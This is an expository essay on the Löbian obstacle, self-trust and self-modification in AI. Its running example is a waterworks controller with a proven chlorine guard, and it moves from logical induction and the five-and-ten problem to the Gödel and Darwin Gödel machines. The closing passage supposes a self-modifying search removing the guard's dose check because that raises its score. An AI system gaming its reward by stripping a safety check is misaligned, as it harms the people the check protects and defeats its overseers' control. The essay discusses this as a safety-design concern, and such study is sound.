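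Benja Fallenstein's method, called parametric polymorphism, lets every controller use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms never specify. For every statement φ(κ), it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Each controller acts only if it can prove "R holds for the next κ days". Today's controller checks today's actions directly. Tomorrow's controller will act only if it can prove that R holds for κ days from tomorrow. From this, the axiom lets today's controller conclude that R holds for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. Including today, that makes κ days, so today's controller has the proof it needs and can approve a successor that follows the same procedure.

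Löb's theorem does not apply here because when the theory proves a statement about κ, its axioms imply only that the statement holds for κ − 1. The axioms are true whichever number κ stands for, by induction. If κ is 0, they hold trivially. If they are true when κ is n, then whatever the theory proves is true for n, which makes the axioms true for n + 1.

The method only works for goals that still make sense when their time horizon is shortened by a day. A controller can't use it to prove that R holds forever. People outside the system can conclude that R holds forever because they know that the theory is true for every κ, which the controller can't prove.

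A third approach adds a stronger assumption. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in the proof assistant HOL4. The proof first constructs a model of higher-order logic, a mathematical structure in which its axioms are true, and ensures that φ means the same thing inside and outside the model. Anything provable is true in the model, so if φ is provable, φ holds.

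As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, Kumar and his collaborators had already defined provability and models of the logic inside HOL4, and had shown that a model of set theory is enough to get a model of the logic. Fallenstein and Kumar then showed that a simpler axiom provides the model of set theory.

That axiom asserts the existence of a large cardinal, an infinity so large that standard set theory can't prove it exists. The principle covers only proofs made without the new axiom, so HOL4 isn't proving its own extended theory reliable, which would violate Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Kumar also extend the method to systems that replace themselves, but this extension requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. These assumptions become part of the trusted base. Many set theorists consider them plausible, but experiments at a waterworks can't test them.

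The fourth approach gives up certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates further. It might assign a probability of 10% to "the trillionth decimal digit of π is 7" until it has computed the digit. Roughly speaking, the probability it assigns to a statement P, given that it will later assign P more than 95%, is at least 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for P is low.

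This kind of self-trust holds even for paradoxical sentences on which an exact version would fail. Let P be the sentence "the inductor will later give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, P is false, so the inductor, conditioning on this, gives P a very low probability instead of 0.5. If it conditions only on the later probability being extremely close to 0.5, it gives P a probability of about 0.5, because it can't predict which side of 0.5 the later probability will fall on. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the inductor limited-precision access to its future beliefs.

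Logical inductors have these properties only in the long run, with no stated time by which their probabilities become reliable. A 95% probability that a dose is safe is also much weaker than the proof of R. But when no proof is available, logical induction is a reasonable account of how a system could trust its later conclusions.

### Trust without proof of safety

An agent might also leave its successor alone because it expects no benefit from changing it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The agents it studies choose whatever has the highest expected value, so they do not need to prove "provable implies true". Stuart Armstrong had earlier observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

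Demski and colleagues consider agents that follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. They assume that results depend only on outward behaviour, so for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy behaves the same way without it and does equally well. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

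They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation makes every decision, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. Realistic agents must decide what to do as situations arise. But an agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent must press a red or green button, forgets its choice, and must then press one again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks that its other choice is red with probability p, then red is worth 5p and green is worth 10(1 − p). It picks red whenever p is above two-thirds, and would do better if it could modify itself to pick green.

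They can prove that this kind of agent doesn't prefer to modify itself, but only by assuming that it never gets stuck in this way. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then explore more detailed ones. They describe all these results as mathematical sketches.

Even a finished theorem of this kind would not show that the controller is safe. A controller that wanted to poison the town might also not want to change itself. But if a controller already had some desirable property, the theorem would give a reason to expect it to keep that property.

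### A new version of the waterworks guard

The Löbian obstacle concerns general trust in whatever a successor may prove. When the operators know the successor's code and the rule it must obey, they can prove directly that it obeys the rule.

Suppose the reasoner proposes a guard that reduces large doses instead of refusing them. With the valve open, a request for "dose d" now adds the smaller of d and 4 − c. The rest of the guard is unchanged, so only case 3 of the proof needs attention. R holds before the step, so c is at most 4 and the amount added is never negative. The new level is at most c + (4 − c) = 4, so R holds afterwards. ∎

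This proof is about chlorine and a valve, not provability, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it. As with any proof, anyone who relies on it must believe its axioms, but the axioms don't have to establish their own truth.

The reasoner might instead propose a guard that does no arithmetic of its own and passes any request that comes with a proof, in Peano arithmetic, that the request preserves R. Showing that this guard obeys R requires showing that if Peano arithmetic proves such a statement, the statement is true. Peano arithmetic can't prove this in general, but set theory can, so the operators can prove the guard correct in set theory while the guard checks proofs in Peano arithmetic. They need only one step down the series of theories, because this guard approves doses and not other guards.

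One step is also enough for a system that replaces its guard indefinitely, provided a single fixed program checks every new guard. As with proof-carrying code, each guard must come with a proof, in Peano arithmetic, that it obeys R. The operators prove once, in set theory, that any guard that passes the check obeys R. The check doesn't rely on the previous guard, so the thousandth replacement is as well supported as the first. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, by Amin, argues for a similar design in programming languages that let software inspect and modify itself. Requiring a proof for every modification makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system.

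This arrangement requires that the reasoner be unable to change the checker, the rule or the logic, so it cannot improve them either. Milawa's method is a partial exception. It involves proving, for each new checker, that if the new checker accepts P, the old one could accept P. This proof does not establish whether P is true, so Löb's theorem does not block it. The method makes proofs shorter, but no new theorems become provable.

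For a waterworks, this restriction hardly matters, because a guard that adds up doses will never need axioms stronger than those of set theory. It would matter more for an AI meant to extend mathematics, or to choose successors for tasks whose rules nobody could write down. In the second case, the lack of written rules would probably cause trouble long before Löb's theorem did.

### Reasoning about actions the agent will not take

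A reasoner that compares its options runs into a different problem with self-reference. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the reasoner has worked out from its own code that it won't request "open" today. It can then prove both "if I request 'open', the tank will burst" and "if I request 'open', everyone in town will be healthier". These statements are vacuously true, so they don't help it decide what to do.

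Probabilities don't automatically help. The probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), and if the agent is certain that it won't do A, this is 0/0.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the five-and-ten problem to show how such reasoning can produce an obviously bad choice. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only money counts. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with, so U always equals A. The agent has the source code of both itself and its world. In the procedure described in the post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, the agent looks for a proof that taking $5 is better, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Such a proof would establish, for some amounts x > y, that A = 5 implies U = x and A = 10 implies U = y.

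One would expect the search to fail, because $10 is more than $5. But let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof, and since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
2. Then A = 5 and U = 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A = 10 is false, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is vacuously true.
4. P is therefore true if it is provable, and the agent can prove this by reading its own code. It has proved □P → P.
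5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. ∎

The agent hasn't made a logical error. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true, but only because the agent never takes the $10. Giving the agent more time to search doesn't help, because the derivation works only if the search is long enough.

The online post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* doubts whether an agent could prove what it will do on finding such a proof, which step 4 depends on. This doubt is reasonable for an agent that stops at the first proof about its options, because it might find a different one first. In the procedure above, however, only a proof that favours $5 ends the search early. The time limit remains a problem because Löb's theorem as stated places no limit on the length of proofs, but a version for proofs of limited length makes the argument work for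 a sufficiently long search.

### Proposed repairs

The agent could search for proofs about its two options, starting with the shortest, and take the better option according to the first proof it finds. In the simple version of the problem, the shortest proof shows that $5 leads to $5 and $10 leads to $10, so the agent chooses correctly. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this depends on how simple the world is. If the world's program is long and complicated but still returns whatever the agent takes, this proof gets longer. The misleading proof barely changes, because it doesn't involve tracing the program's steps, so the agent can find it first.

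Another suggestion is to make the agent slightly uncertain about its situation or its own hardware. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same argument about that 95%. Uncertainty about hardware removes the division by zero but may give absurd answers. In one example, an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It concludes that going right has terrible consequences, because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things. It may then go left every time for this reason alone, without learning anything about the path on the right.

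Epsilon-exploration makes the agent occasionally take each action at random, so it learns the results from experience. The agent must not be able to predict when this will happen. One way to ensure this is to make the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. An agent with this rule can't safely conclude that it will never take the $10, so the misleading proof no longer works.

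By exploring, an agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard with an interviewer who judges character extremely well. A single random theft might go unpunished, but an applicant who regularly chose to steal would never get the job.

At a waterworks, random exploration has a more practical drawback, because some actions are too dangerous to try even once. The guard would block a dose that breaks R, so the reasoner could explore without over-chlorinating the town's water. But if the guard enforced only R, the reasoner might still open the valve while a worker was in the pipe.

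Demski and Garrabrant present the problem of choosing between two bills as evidence that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how an agent inside the world should evaluate actions it doesn't take. They don't expect future machines to fail at this choice. People make choices without such a theory, and so do language models, which don't choose actions by searching for proofs about their own code.

The problem is much easier from outside the agent, because a designer can replace the agent with one that takes the $10 and see what happens. The proof of R uses this outside view, since it establishes the effect of every possible request.

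A change to the guard should be considered from the same outside view. In the model of the current guard, the valve is never open with c at 5, so any claim about what would happen if it were is vacuously true. Finding out what dropping the check on doses would do requires modeling a guard without that check.

### From the Gödel machine to benchmark tests

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only when it has proved that the change would increase its expected utility, the value it is trying to maximise. It searches for these proofs while working on its ordinary task, using axioms that describe its code, hardware, environment, and utility. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the program that searches for proofs.

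Some changes would fit this scheme well, such as replacing a sorting routine with a faster one that always gives the same output. But to install a better proof searcher, a machine has to expect good results from the changes that the new version will later make based on its own proofs. If both versions use the same theory, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle again.

The machine also needs a world model. At the waterworks, a Gödel machine whose axioms stated that chlorine mixes instantly could prove that larger, less frequent doses would be an improvement, and then send water with 8 mg/L of chlorine into the town. For most changes to a language model, such as rewording its instructions, nobody has axioms from which to prove any benefit. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that the idea had no feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the best-known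 system built with them omits the proof.

That system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, tests its changes instead. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a growing archive of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. Because an agent is itself software, it can edit its own code.

1. The system selects a parent agent from the archive.
2. The parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent.
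3. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent qualifies, and otherwise discards it.

Keeping an archive lets the search return to older agents and develop them in other directions, so it does not depend on one line of descent. The system does not need to prove that its own reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. However, a change that improves test results is not guaranteed to be an improvement outside the tests.

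The faulty guard that checks chlorine only on opening, for example, would pass any number of tests in which the dose comes first. Testing many candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose a search produces 1,000 controllers, each of which fails on 1% of the situations it will meet. Each has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing 300 random tests, so we would expect about 50 of them to pass. Passing 300 tests is therefore much weaker evidence for controllers selected by a large search than for a single controller chosen in advance.

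Several newer systems develop the same idea. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, which is the agent and its descendants. This could favour an agent with a mediocre score if its modifications tend to turn out well. The survey describes it as an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. None of these systems has to prove that a modification is beneficial before making it.

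Self-modifying systems also differ in how much of themselves they can change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the process that selects parents and maintains the archive is fixed, and its developers leave changing it to future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

The waterworks could use tests for the reasoner and proofs for the guard. A search of this kind could rewrite the reasoner any number of times, with tests to measure how well each version ran the plant, and the proof of R would still hold. The guard and the program that checks its proofs would have to stay outside the part the search could edit. Otherwise, a search that rewarded completed requests might remove the guard's check on doses because doing so raises the score.
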